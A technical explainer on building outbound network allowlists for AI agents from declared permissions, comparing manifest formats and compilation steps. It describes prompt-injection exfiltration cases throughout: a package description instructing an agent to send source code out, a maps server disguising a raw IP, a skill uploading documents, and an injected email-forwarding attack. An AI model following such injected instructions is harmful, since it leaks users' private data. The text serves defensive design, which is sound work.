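# Deriving network allowlists for AI agents from declared permissions

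## Outbound allowlists for AI agents and the two ways they go wrong

An outbound allowlist lists the internet destinations a program may contact, and the system that enforces it blocks every other connection. Network administrators have long kept such lists for servers and offices. Operators now use them for AI agents too, because an agent that can read private data and reach any internet address can send that data out, and outsiders can trick it into doing so.

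An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. Given a goal, it selects a tool, reads the result and repeats until it judges the goal met. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security design for agents that run computing infrastructure, describes this loop. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a web search or a shell that executes commands. Agents get many of their tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data over the Model Context Protocol, a standard the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that documents a code base. One MCP server reads and writes the local files, a second fetches web pages about the interfaces the code uses, and the model decides when to call each. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts,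 that an agent loads and follows.

Tools, servers and the scripts inside skills can all open network connections. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li et al., 2025) scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP applications and found network calls in 1,438 of them. Many MCP servers run as ordinary processes on the user's machine with the user's privileges, so nothing in the protocol stops a calendar tool from contacting any host at all.

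Suppose an agent keeps a software project's libraries up to date. It reads the project's repository, checks a Python package index for newer releases, opens a pull request (a proposed change for a person to review) and posts a note to the team chat. The repository is private, and strangers wrote the package descriptions the agent reads on the index.

### How an agent leaks data

That agent combines the three properties that Willison (2025) warns about in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The model reads everything as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably tell its operator's instructions from instructions in a web page. Prompt injection, a term Willison coined, exploits this. For example, an attacker could publish a package whose description contains an instruction to send the project's source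 code somewhere, and the agent may follow it. Willison also cites a similar example from OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, in which a planted bug report contains a request to run a script that posts the latest commit to an outside site. Even a request to load an image can leak data, because its URL can contain stolen text.

*Silent Egress* (2026) measured how readily a model follows instructions hidden in a web page. The experimenters placed the instructions in the page's body, title, metadata or link text and had an agent read it, using Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for 480 runs in all. When the agent fetched the page directly, it sent data to the attacker's endpoint in 88% of runs. In 120 runs on harmless pages, it never contacted that endpoint. The model is small and old by current standards, so the 88% figure does not carry over to today's agents,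 but they are still vulnerable at some lower rate. Podala Narasimha cites benchmark studies in which tool-using agents remained susceptible even with defenses built into the model.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) compares defenses by what each has to recognize. A filter that reads outgoing text has to recognize the secret, so it fails once the attacker gets the model to encode the secret first. A destination allowlist avoids this problem because it limits where data may go, whatever the data is, but it makes the agent less useful when the work needs open destinations. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) likewise puts control of egress (traffic leaving the agent's environment) in the network rather than in prompts or output filters. Past incidents are consistent with this approach. Willison lists exploits against products from Microsoft, Google, GitHub and others, and says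 the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data left.

A lecture from UT Austin points out that a task often requires one of the three ingredients, so the defender has to remove another. The dependency agent is a harder case than the lecture's because its job requires the private repository, text from strangers, and some outside communication. An allowlist can narrow the outside communication but cannot remove it, so the remaining risk depends on which destinations are still allowed.

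### Default deny and the enforcement point

Under default deny, a connection fails unless a rule permits it. Podala Narasimha starts every agent with this policy and then permits connections to three things: the cluster's name lookup service, the gateway through which the agent calls its tools, and a short list of external hostnames, typically just the model provider's. Commercial sandboxes (environments that limit what a program can touch) also support default deny with an allowlist. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a list of allowed hosts that, once set by a developer, blocks all other hosts. A list of forbidden sites is a much weaker control, because an attacker can register a new address.

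An allowlist can filter only on information available to the enforcement point, the component that applies the list to real connections. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an optional sandbox in which shell commands can reach the network only through a proxy on the same machine. A command that needs a page from pypi.org, the main Python package index, sends the proxy that hostname. The proxy compares it with the list of allowed domains, which according to Anthropic starts out empty, and opens the connection if it finds a match. Otherwise the connection waits for a decision or fails, depending on the settings. Docker also sends its sandboxed agents' traffic through an HTTP proxy that filters by domain. Neither proxy examines the contents of encrypted traffic by default. Under this design, a program that ignores the proxy settings, as most database drivers do, cannot connect even to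 a permitted host.

A firewall that filters on IP addresses, the numbers used to route packets, has less information to work with, because a packet's IP and TCP headers contain no hostname (Cloudflare, 2025). An administrator therefore has to translate each hostname into IP addresses, which belong to an outside company that may change them at any time. Some of Cloudflare's customers wrote scripts to track the changes.

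Shared hosting makes this worse. Many sites sit behind a content delivery network (CDN), which serves many unrelated customers from one pool of addresses. Rig Research's *Pitfall* (2026) records a firewall rule that permitted the address range Anthropic publishes for its API. The rule was valid, but every call was blocked because the traffic went first to Cloudflare's addresses. An administrator could instead permit the CDN's whole range, but that would also allow traffic to the CDN's other customers. In *Why we recommend FQDN-based allowlisting*, Amoiridis says customers of the software vendor Workbrew would have to do this if their firewall accepts only IP rules. Translating hostnames into IP addresses can therefore make a list too narrow or far too wide, and Podala Narasimha concludes that IP rules are inadequate for agents. Hostname rules can still be applied at the network level. Cloudflare's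 gateway, for example, answers each name lookup with a temporary stand-in address, which it can then use to match packets to the hostname.

Any enforcement point controls only the traffic that passes through it. Claude Code sandboxes shell commands but not its built-in web fetching or local MCP servers. GitLab warns that if a job lacks the privileges to create the sandbox for GitLab's own agents, the agent runs with no network policy unless an administrator has turned on a setting that makes the job fail.

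### Where the list comes from

Someone still has to decide which destinations to permit. The guiding rule is least privilege, which means a program should have only the access its job requires. Podala Narasimha makes the rule stricter for agents by scoping access to the task rather than to the agent product.

The simplest method is to write the list by hand. OpenAI (2026) has published a fragment of the configuration it uses for Codex internally, which permits login.microsoftonline.com and the subdomains of openai.com and blocks the text-sharing site pastebin.com. Domains that are neither expected nor blocked require approval. Anyone can check a list that short, but longer ones tend to become outdated. A bare list of hosts doesn't include the reason for each entry, so when a team drops a tool, nobody knows which hosts can be removed. The rules for applying the list also cause trouble. GitLab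 calls its own "easy to get wrong", and gives as examples whether a project's allowlist applies at all and whether a denied domain overrides a recommended one.

Alternatively, an operator can let the agent run unrestricted for a while, record every host it contacts and permit those hosts. No allowlist restricts the agent during that period, and the recording misses hosts needed only for tasks that did not come up. If a prompt injection makes the agent contact an attacker's host during the recording, that host is permitted too. Li and colleagues chose to analyze source code partly because runtime monitoring can miss implicit behavior and programs can evade it.

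A derived allowlist starts from a declaration, a machine-readable statement of what an agent, tool or skill needs to access. Software then turns the declaration into a list of permitted hosts. *AgentBound* is a framework that does this for MCP servers, modeled on Android app permissions. Bühler and colleagues argue that declared access gives operators a policy they can audit and enforce, and that prompt manipulation alone cannot bypass it. They print the code of a malicious Google Maps server, which starts with the genuine host, maps.googleapis.com, and then replaces it with a raw IP address. The code assembles that address from character codes, so someone reading the source quickly would notice nothing odd. If the declaration names only the genuine host, the enforcement point blocks the other address however the code disguises it.

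A reviewer can read the declaration before anything runs and ask why a maps tool would need a file-sharing site. When a team adds or removes a tool, it can regenerate the list, which drops any hosts that only the old tool needed. If an agent later tries to connect to an undeclared host, either the declaration is incomplete or something has gone wrong. A hand-written list offers some of these benefits if its maintainers are disciplined, but a list learned from traffic offers very few because it is built on the assumption that past behavior was correct.

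None of this stops a malicious author from declaring the attacker's host, or a hurried one from declaring everything. Bühler and colleagues also concede that access control cannot prevent misuse within the declared limits.

### Excess and shortfall

Let N be the set of destinations that legitimate work needs, and L the set that the derived list permits. The list can then be wrong in two ways:

- Excess is L minus N, the destinations that the list permits and the work does not need.
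- Shortfall is N minus L, the destinations that the work needs and the list refuses.

Suppose the dependency agent needs three hosts: api.github.com for the repository and pull request, pypi.org for the package index, and slack.com for chat. Its author started from a declaration for a JavaScript project, which brought in the JavaScript package registry. The author later added the chat step without declaring it.

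| Host | In N (needed) | In L (permitted) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| api.github.com | yes | yes | correct |
| pypi.org | yes | yes | correct |
| registry.npmjs.org | no | yes | excess |
| slack.com | yes | no | shortfall |

L and N each contain three hosts, so comparing their sizes would not reveal either error. The missing chat host causes a failure on the first run, and someone will probably complain, but the extra registry causes no failure and can stay on the list for years until an injected instruction uses it. UT Austin's lecture lists publishing a package as one way data can leave, so an open package registry is a risk.

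Either error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. An empty list has no excess, but its shortfall is all of N. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that Codex's default of no network access blocks legitimate dependency downloads along with uploads. A list that permits everything has no shortfall but unlimited excess. A claim that a list "blocks exfiltration" or "never breaks a build" therefore means little unless both its excess and its shortfall are reported.

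The sets also depend on what counts as one destination. In the table, api.github.com is correct, but that host also serves a vast number of repositories besides the team's own. If a destination includes the URL path, N shrinks to the team's repository and the same entry has a large excess. Anthropic and Docker both warn that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can make exfiltration possible.

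N is the hardest part to determine. For the dependency agent it is nearly fixed, because the job is the same each time. A general-purpose agent chooses its tools and their arguments at run time, so its destinations depend on the request and on the results of earlier tool calls. If a user asks why a build fails, the answer may be in a compiler's documentation or on a vendor's status page that no author would have thought to declare. Let N(r) be the hosts that a single request r needs. A list with no shortfall on any request has to contain the union of every N(r), and most of that union is excess for any particular request. Traffic logs do not determine N either, because they record an injected agent's connections alongside the legitimate ones.

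One response is to scope access to the task, which replaces one large combined allowlist with several smaller ones. Claude Code goes further in its auto mode, where the model lists the extra hosts each command needs. A separate classifier reviews the hosts together with the command, and any approval lasts only while that command runs. The model is in effect writing a new declaration for each command. This declaration can match the request closely, but a model compromised by prompt injection can write one too. Protection then depends on the classifier's judgment and on any domains the operator has denied outright.

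## What an author can declare about network destinations

A derived allowlist can only be as precise as the declaration it comes from, and declaration formats vary widely. Some have a single entry that covers all network access. Others let an author specify hostnames, and the most detailed format compared here also covers the port, the calling program, the HTTP method and the URL path.

### Formats that name no hosts

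AgentBound, the permission framework for MCP servers, uses a manifest in which a server's author picks from 18 capabilities, such as reading files or recording audio. General outgoing network access is a single capability, `mcp.ac.network.client`. Bühler and colleagues derived these capabilities by collecting 16 uses of AI agents from the research literature and matching each to the closest Android permissions. Nearly all of the uses needed Android's INTERNET permission, which covers any host, and AgentBound's network capability kept that scope.

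*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun et al., 2026) defines a similar manifest for skills and divides network access by the kind of request. Its permissions are FETCH_WEB for reading pages, POST_WEB for submitting data, INTERACT_WEB for operating a browser, and CALL_EXTERNAL_API for using outside services. This division stops some attacks. In one example, an attacker adds a "backup" step to a skill that edits Word documents, and the step's script uploads the document to the attacker's server. SkillGuard blocks the script because the skill's manifest has no POST_WEB entry. If the skill had needed to post data to any site, its manifest would have included POST_WEB, and SkillGuard would have allowed the upload.

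These vocabularies cover nearly every kind of access. Pan and colleagues recorded 1,408 resource uses in a set of 1,260 skills and could classify all but one. But the vocabularies don't identify destinations. Suppose the dependency agent's manifest contains only `mcp.ac.network.client`. The agent needs api.github.com, pypi.org and slack.com, while a weather tool with an identical entry needs none of them. Software reading the entry cannot tell the two apart, so it must permit either no hosts or every host. Only a missing entry is informative, because a server that declares no network access gets an empty list, which is correct if the declaration is accurate.

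In AgentBound, the missing hosts come from either the server's developer or the user. If a server only ever contacts one service, its developer can put that address in the manifest, and whoever sets up the agent can import it. If the address depends on the job, the user supplies it. Bühler and colleagues describe a documentation agent that uses a web-fetching server. The server's developer cannot know which site a given project will need, so the user specifies the exact URL in a consent dialog on the first run. If a value changes on every run, the user has to consent every time. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest lacks, the enforcement engine aborts the run.

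The manifest therefore sets an upper limit on kinds of access, and people fill in the destinations. This works well for an agent with a fixed job, such as the dependency agent, whose three hosts belong in the manifest. An agent that answers open-ended questions would constantly interrupt its user to approve destinations, and a user waiting for an answer is likely to approve any request.

Pan and colleagues noticed the same gap when they examined attacks that got past SkillGuard. Their syntax has an optional field for narrowing an entry, but the network permissions themselves name no hosts, and they conclude that manifests should ideally list the domains or URLs a skill may contact. Listing the email service's host would not have stopped one of the attacks they describe, in which an injected instruction told an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to an outsider. The skill needed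 only the permissions it already had for ordinary sending, and forwarded mail leaves through the same host.

### Formats that name hosts

OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0*, a manifest from the nonprofit security organisation for skills that run in several agent products, has a field for hosts:

```yaml
permissions:
  network:
    allow:
      - api.example.com
    deny: "*"
```

The wildcard denies everything, and the `allow` entry makes an exception. The manifest contains a hash of the skill's contents and, for production use, a signature. A reviewer can use these to detect later changes, but not to check that the host list is accurate. The format has no field for a port, method or path, and it does not specify whether an entry includes subdomains.

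GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run an AI agent as an automated job on a repository, take a similar list, documented in GitHub's *Network Permissions*. The dependency agent suits this format, and its declaration could be:

```yaml
network:
  allowed:
    - python
    - "api.github.com"
    - "slack.com"
```

This version corrects both earlier errors by removing the JavaScript registry and adding the chat host. `python` is an ecosystem identifier, a short name that expands to a maintained group of hosts, here those of Python's package managers and registries. GitHub recommends identifiers over individual domains. With an identifier, authors don't have to find every host that a package manager contacts. But the dependency agent only looks up release numbers on pypi.org, so it doesn't need any other host in the group. Writing `"pypi.org"` instead of `python` would exclude the others.

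A workflow with no `network` field gets `defaults`, a set of basic infrastructure hosts that includes common package mirrors. An empty field, `network: {}`, blocks all network access. GitHub also applies the list to text, replacing URLs from unlisted domains with "(redacted)" so that stolen data cannot leave inside a link.

Codex uses permission profiles, which combine file rules with network rules and are still in beta. This shortened example comes from OpenAI's *Permissions*:

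```toml
[permissions.project-edit.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.project-edit.network.domains]
"api.openai.com" = "allow"
"*.github.com" = "allow"
"tracking.example.com" = "deny"
```

The line `enabled = true` gives commands full network access unless domain rules follow, so an author who forgets those rules allows every destination. The profile also governs only the commands that Codex runs in its local sandbox. If the dependency agent posted its note to the team chat through an MCP server, the profile would neither permit nor block the connection.

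The same text can produce different lists in the Codex, GitHub and OWASP formats. In Codex, `example.com` matches only that host, and `*.example.com` matches only its subdomains. In GitHub's format, either entry matches both example.com and all its subdomains. Copying host entries from GitHub to Codex therefore narrows the list, and copying them the other way widens it. Deny rules are riskier to copy. OWASP's `deny: "*"` only makes sense if a specific `allow` entry overrides it, but GitHub and Codex give precedence to the blocked domain, so OWASP's example would permit nothing under their rule.

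### Ports, programs, methods and paths

NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running agents such as OpenClaw in a sandbox, has the most detailed format of the group. An entry names a host and port, the programs that may connect, and the permitted HTTP methods and paths. According to NVIDIA's *Customize the Sandbox Network Policy*, the sandbox permits a connection only when the endpoint, port, method and program all match. For example, the baseline policy in NVIDIA's *Network Policies* lets OpenClaw read from the JavaScript package registry with GET requests on port 443. Under that policy alone, a script the agent has written cannot contact the registry, and OpenClaw cannot publish to it. The sandbox identifies the calling program by its path and a hash of its file (NVIDIA, *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound network connections?*, 2026), so an attacker cannot gain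 access just by giving another program the same name.

The marketplace SkillsMP hosts a copy of NVIDIA's instructions for writing such entries. In the same layout, the dependency agent's access to a repository called acme/app might look like this:

```yaml
endpoints:
  - host: api.github.com
    port: 443
    protocol: rest
    enforcement: enforce
    rules:
      - allow: { method: GET, path: "/repos/acme/app/**" }
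      - allow: { method: POST, path: "/repos/acme/app/pulls" }
binaries:
  - { path: /usr/bin/curl }
```

These rules block access to every other repository on the host, which removes most of the excess access that a plain `api.github.com` entry allows. They would also break the agent, because it has to create a branch and commit the change before it can open a pull request, and GitHub's API handles those steps at other paths. To declare hosts, an author has to know which services the agent uses, but declaring paths also requires knowing how each service's API works and updating the declaration when the API changes.

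Rules that check a request's method and path also need a more intrusive proxy. HTTPS encrypts both, so the proxy has to decrypt each request before it can check them, as NVIDIA notes. GitHub's format accepts URL patterns such as `https://api.github.com/repos/*/issues` only if the proxy decrypts requests.

Authors can still write broad rules in a detailed format. A newer edition of NVIDIA's *Network Policies* includes a "Personal" tier whose rule matches any hostname on ports 80 and 443, with any method or path, as long as the address falls within permitted ranges. In Codex, `"*" = "allow"` has a similar effect.

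An author who wants to permit only release lookups on pypi.org would get the following from each format:

| Format | Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AgentManifest (AgentBound) | `mcp.ac.network.client` | no particular host until someone supplies one |
| SkillGuard manifest | `FETCH_WEB` | reading pages on any host |
| Universal Skill Format | `pypi.org` | pypi.org, subdomains undefined |
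| GitHub Agentic Workflows | `"pypi.org"` | pypi.org and its subdomains |
| Codex profile | `"pypi.org" = "allow"` | pypi.org only |
| NemoClaw policy | pypi.org, port 443, GET, `/usr/bin/curl` | GET requests from one program |

### What a contract adds

Some frameworks call the declaration a contract. In software engineering, a programmer writes a contract to state the conditions that must hold before and after a piece of code runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) extends the idea to a whole agent session. Its contracts contain preconditions, rules about the agent's state, rules about its actions, and recovery steps for when the agent breaks a rule. Hard rules must hold at every step, while an agent may break soft rules briefly. An agent satisfies the contract if it meets two conditions, each with probability at least p. It must keep every hard rule throughout the session,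 and if the share of soft rules it satisfies falls below 1 − δ, it must bring that share back to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Bhardwaj considers an agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each of 100 independent steps. It completes the session without a violation only 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the chance that none goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95. Recovery helps with a rule about professional tone, because the agent can rewrite a rude reply, but it doesn't help with network access, because the agent cannot recall a file it has already sent.

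Bhardwaj's contract language has no dedicated field for destinations. Its rules compare a named field with a value, a range, a pattern or a set. An author could write a hard rule that a field called `destination_host` must belong to a set of three hosts, but would have to invent the field and make sure the monitor receives its value. Other authors' contracts might not use the same field, so software could not rely on it to derive allowlists.

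Enforcement is also weaker. The monitor runs inside the agent's loop, so it would probably miss a connection opened by a script the agent starts. In Bhardwaj's experiments, it logged violations of hard rules without attempting recovery. A contract is a good place to require risk disclaimers from a financial adviser, one of Bhardwaj's examples, but an allowlist still needs a separate declaration of hosts.

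### What skill authors declare in practice

The Agent Skills specification, which defines the layout of a skill's main file, has one field that resembles a permission, `allowed-tools`. An author uses it to pre-approve tools, and it does not restrict any. In at least one major agent, listing the shell removes the confirmation prompt before shell commands, while unlisted tools stay available behind their usual prompts. A skill that lists no tools can therefore reach the same hosts as one that lists them all, if the user keeps approving the prompts. Even a correct entry would not identify hosts, because a shell command can contact any host that the session can. An author may also mention network access in a free-text compatibility field, but software cannot check prose against a skill's code.

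Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, measured how skill authors use `allowed-tools`. They took 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, 3,947 from SkillsMP and 2,362 from ClawHub, leaving out the most popular skills and those that nobody installs. A language model, usually Claude Haiku 4.5, read every file in each skill and inferred what the skill could do. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox while the researchers recorded its activity. They compared each skill's `allowed-tools` field with the inferred capabilities across the five classes of capability that both could express, including shell execution, file reading and network egress.

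Most authors declared nothing. Of the 6,061 skills whose header the researchers could parse, 770 pre-approved any tool, or 12.7%. The model found evidence of network egress in 31% of the full set and of shell execution in half. The 770 declarations divide as follows:

| Declaration compared with inferred capabilities | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understates only | 300 | 39% |
| Overstates only | 147 | 19% |
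| Understates one class and overstates another | 157 | 20% |
| Matches | 166 | 22% |

Overall, 59% of declarations understated at least one class and 39% overstated at least one. Authors on ClawHub declared more often than those on SkillsMP (17.7% against 9.9%), but 88% of their declarations understated the skill, compared with 31% on SkillsMP. These percentages imply that ClawHub accounts for about three quarters of the understated declarations, so the overall 59% depends heavily on that one marketplace.

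Skill authors often listed file reading that the skill did not need, and often left out shell execution and network egress. These omissions make it harder to derive an allowlist, because those two classes determine whether the skill needs any hosts at all.

The percentages depend on a model's reading of each skill. Metano Labs, which employs three of the five authors, built the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated it. If the model attributes capabilities to skills that lack them, the understated share is too high. The sandbox runs provide a partial check. When run, 91 of the declaring skills used at least one of the comparable capabilities, and 54 of those (again 59%) used a class they had not declared. But most runs had no control, and where there was one, the agent invoked the shell in every control run, so some of the recorded activity came from the agent rather than the skill.

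The finding that there are few declarations is more reliable, since it only requires counting headers. It is also enough to support Pandey and colleagues' main recommendation that marketplaces should derive a capability profile from a skill's files and not rely on the author's description.

### Whether enforcement changes the direction of error

App developers tended to make the opposite mistake and request too many permissions. Stowaway, a research tool from 2011, compared the permissions Android apps requested with those they needed, and other researchers have made similar comparisons for browser extensions and Alexa voice skills. According to Pandey and colleagues, developers on all of these platforms asked for more than they needed, and agent skills differ because of enforcement. An Android app could not use a permission it had not requested, whereas `allowed-tools` restricts nothing,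 so an agent skill can do far more than it lists.

This explanation is convincing for Android. Developers notice a missing permission the first time they test an app, just as they would notice a missing host, but they rarely notice an unnecessary permission.

The absence of enforcement explains the data on skills less well. The field restricts nothing on either marketplace, yet the rate of understatement is almost three times as high on ClawHub. It also restricts no class of capability, yet skill authors overstate file reading and understate shell execution. Pandey and colleagues attribute this second pattern to vocabulary, saying that authors over-request capabilities they can name concretely and miss diffuse ones, such as outbound connections. The lack of enforcement explains why omissions persist, but something else must explain how common they are and which capabilities they affect.

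The comparison itself also has a problem. An Android developer who omits a permission the app needs has made a mistake, but a skill author may leave the shell out of `allowed-tools` deliberately, so that the agent keeps asking before it runs a command. Pandey and colleagues count this as understatement, although they acknowledge that the prompts remain. For this field, overstatement is the error that changes what the agent may do, because it removes prompts for tools the skill does not need. They found overstatement in 304 skills.

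Their data come from a single scan of each skill, without enforcement, so they cannot show how authors would respond to enforcement. A derived allowlist would enforce the declarations, and omissions that nobody notices today would then cause failures. Pan and colleagues, who did enforce their manifests, suspect that missing entries blocked some legitimate work. Authors would presumably add entries, and the quickest fix is a broad entry, such as a wildcard or a whole ecosystem, because it is the least likely to fail again. If so, skill declarations would come to resemble Android's, with fewer missing entries but more unnecessary ones.

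## Turning a declaration into a list of permitted hosts

The compiler that turns a declaration into an allowlist has to add hosts the author never wrote, such as the model provider's, and remove hosts the organisation forbids. GitHub, GitLab, OpenAI and AgentBound each do part of this work. Their methods combine into nine steps:

1. Validate the declaration, and stop if it is malformed.
2. Expand each ecosystem identifier into its hosts.
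3. Add each tool's fixed endpoints, such as the one API that a maps server calls.
4. Add the platform's baseline, meaning the hosts it supplies to every agent.
5. Take the union across tools.
6. Subtract the denied hosts.
7. Intersect the result with the administrator's ceiling, the widest set of destinations the organisation permits, whatever a project declares.
8. Normalise the wildcards by rewriting them in the enforcement point's syntax and dropping redundant entries.
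9. Emit the rules in the format the enforcement point reads.

In pseudocode:

```text
derive(tools, baseline, denied, ceiling, target):
    allowed = {}
    for tool in tools:
        validate(tool.declaration)
        hosts = expand(tool.declaration) ∪ tool.fixed_endpoints ∪ baseline
        allowed = allowed ∪ hosts
    allowed = (allowed − denied) ∩ ceiling
    return emit(normalise(allowed, target), target)
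```

GitHub's gh-aw, which compiles Agentic Workflows, performs several of these steps before the agent runs. According to gh-aw's *workflow Package* documentation (2026), it parses the settings at the top of a workflow file, validates them in several passes and writes a lock file, the job that GitHub then executes. The compiled job passes the permitted hosts to the firewall in an `--allow-domains` argument. A reviewer who wants to know what `python` permits should therefore read the compiled job as well as the declaration.

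Validation catches a misspelt field but doesn't check whether the declaration is true. The allowlist also depends on which copy of the declaration the compiler reads. According to GitLab's *Agent configuration file syntax*, GitLab reads a project's file only from the default branch, even when the agent runs on another branch. An agent hijacked by prompt injection could commit a wider declaration to its own branch, but the new hosts would have no effect until someone merged the change into the default branch.

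GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about the compiler's strict mode, which is on by default. According to the *Network Configuration Guide*, strict mode rejects every host outside the known ecosystems, so the dependency agent could not declare slack.com without turning strict mode off. According to the reference page for the same setting, strict mode accepts custom hosts and only warns developers who write pypi.org where they could have written `python`. Both versions encourage the dependency agent's developer to allow the whole `python` group instead of the one Python host the agent needs.

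### Compiling the dependency agent's list

In GitHub's format, the dependency agent declares `python`, api.github.com and slack.com. GitHub's *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of its allowlist reference, lists hosts in similar groups for another product, the Copilot cloud agent. The counts below use those groups in place of gh-aw's own, which may differ by some hosts.

Suppose the author follows GitHub's advice and includes `defaults`, the basic infrastructure group. The team doesn't use the Conda package manager, so it denies anaconda.org. The organisation's ceiling permits the infrastructure hosts, the model provider, api.github.com, slack.com, pypi.org, and pythonhosted.org with its subdomains.

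| Step | Change | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | `python`, api.github.com, slack.com | 3 |
| Expand identifiers | `python` becomes 13 hosts | 15 |
| Add fixed endpoints | the tools' own hosts are already there | 15 |
| Add the baseline | 34 infrastructure hosts and the model provider | 50 |
| Take the union | the tools' copies of the baseline merge | 50 |
| Subtract denied hosts | anaconda.org and conda.anaconda.org go | 48 |
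| Intersect with the ceiling | eight more Python hosts go | 40 |
| Normalise | two entries that others already cover go | 38 |

The baseline adds the most entries, 35, compared with a net 12 for the `python` identifier. Of the 34 infrastructure hosts, 23 belong to certificate authorities, which programs contact to check whether a website's certificate is still valid. The rest serve Ubuntu packages, general package mirrors and JSON schemas. The table counts `defaults` as baseline because it is the same for every project, although it is formally an identifier like `python`. The table also counts the model provider as one host, but each engine GitHub supports has its own built-in list.

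An author who left out `defaults` and wrote pypi.org instead of `python` would get four entries, one for each of the three hosts the work needs and one for the model provider. However, GitHub's guide marks `defaults` as required. Whether the extra 34 hosts do any harm depends on what an attacker could do with them, which a later section covers.

The order of the steps can change the result. In the pseudocode, the ceiling applies to the baseline too, so if an administrator forgot to permit the model provider, the agent could not run. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a baseline that nobody can remove. On GitLab.com it has five entries: localhost, host.docker.internal, gitlab.com, its subdomains, and the service that runs the agent's workflow. A fixed baseline prevents the failure, but the administrator's ceiling then doesn't cover everything the agent can reach.

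### Ecosystem identifiers and preset bundles

Identifiers are useful because a package manager's hosts are not always obvious. Python's installer, pip, looks up a package on pypi.org but downloads the file from files.pythonhosted.org, so if an author declared only pypi.org, every installation would fail. But with identifiers, the author no longer controls the list, and a vendor's update can change what a project permits the next time someone compiles it.

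Vendors also offer presets that cover many languages at once. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the domains in one called Common dependencies, for Codex tasks that run in OpenAI's cloud, and Kiro's *Internet Access* describes a preset of the same name for another coding agent. The three lists that follow come from published documentation:

| Preset | Entries | Python entries, including Conda | Default |
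|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent, recommended allowlist | 216 | 13 | on |
| GitLab, recommended domains | 171 | 14 | off |
| Codex cloud, Common dependencies | 71 | 6 | off |

Only two Python entries, pypi.org and pypi.python.org, appear in all three lists. Copilot's list includes a download site for the machine-learning library PyTorch, and GitLab's includes test.pypi.org, where developers practise publishing packages. The vendors evidently disagree about what a Python project needs, so a team that moves its agent to another product may gain or lose hosts without editing its declaration.

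The length of a preset is a poor guide to how many hosts it permits. OpenAI's list is the shortest, but it contains google.com, microsoft.com and azure.com. It doesn't contain registry.npmjs.org, from which JavaScript's package manager downloads packages, so the preset works for JavaScript projects only if the entry npmjs.org also covers its subdomains. In that case, google.com also covers all of its subdomains. GitLab lists subdomains individually and has five entries for the two npmjs domains, where OpenAI has two.

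GitLab's preset would supply most of the dependency agent's allowlist. The agent's three declared hosts and GitLab's five baseline entries make eight. Setting `include_recommended_allowed: true` adds the preset's 171 domains, three of which are already listed, for a total of 176. GitLab warns that the preset's domains could be used for exfiltration and advises enabling them only when necessary.

OpenAI also lets operators limit requests from Codex's cloud tasks to the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. An operator could combine this setting with any of the presets to block ordinary uploads. But the setting applies to every host, so the dependency agent could still read pypi.org and could no longer open a pull request or post to the chat.

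### One list for the agent or one for each tool

Combining the tools' host lists into one shared list lets every tool connect to every host on it. The dependency agent has three tools that each need a different host, so a shared list permits nine combinations of tool and host, only three of which are needed. In general, n tools that share a list L have n × |L| permitted combinations, while separate lists permit only the sum of their lengths.

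The difference matters most when a tool is malicious. Under a shared list, a package-index server with hidden upload code could send data to api.github.com using an attacker's GitHub account, whereas with its own list it could contact only pypi.org. Separate lists can also leave out much of the baseline, since an MCP server that only looks up packages doesn't need to call the model provider.

Per-tool lists help less against prompt injection. An injected model can read source code through the repository tool and then post it through the chat tool, and each tool's list would allow the connection. The lists still prevent the model from sending the code through a tool whose list doesn't include the destination. In AgentBound's example, an attacker injects instructions to send file contents to malicious.org through a web-fetching server. The attempt fails because that server's list contains only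 a documentation site.

Separate lists require an enforcement point that can distinguish the tools. AgentBox, the part of AgentBound that enforces manifests, runs each MCP server in its own container. GitHub's `network` field applies to a whole workflow, so an author who wants separate lists has to split the job into several workflows.

Some agents delegate part of a task to sub-agents, which may have their own declarations. If the compiler added a sub-agent's declaration to its parent's, the agent could gain hosts by delegating. The Python library agentguard prevents this with its `attenuate` function, which ensures that a sub-agent never has more access than its parent. The function keeps only the tools, data sources and endpoints that appear in both declarations. It also combines the two lists of forbidden tools and takes the lower of each numeric limit, such as the permitted depth of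 delegation.

This can leave a sub-agent without access to a host it needs. If the dependency agent starts a sub-agent to summarise release notes, and the sub-agent declares pypi.org and readthedocs.org, the intersection contains only pypi.org. To let the sub-agent read the notes, the author has to add readthedocs.org to the parent's declaration, although the parent never contacts it.

### How entries match hosts

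GitHub's entries cover subdomains automatically and Codex's do not, so a compiler that emits rules for both has to translate:

| Hosts to permit | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Codex permission profile |
|---|---|---|
| example.com and all subdomains | `example.com` | `**.example.com` |
| example.com only | no domain entry does this | `example.com` |
| subdomains only | no domain entry does this | `*.example.com` |

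The README of OpenAI's network proxy for Codex, *codex-network-proxy* (2026), lists both single- and double-asterisk wildcards. The double asterisk covers a base domain and all its subdomains in one entry, so GitHub rules translate exactly to Codex. Some Codex rules have no GitHub equivalent. A Codex profile can permit slack.com alone, while the nearest GitHub entry also permits hooks.slack.com, which accepts messages from outside programs. Blocking the subdomains in GitHub's format would also block slack.com, because the wildcard matches the base domain and blocks take precedence. A GitHub entry without a prefix also permits unencrypted HTTP, so allowing only HTTPS requires writing `https://slack.com`.

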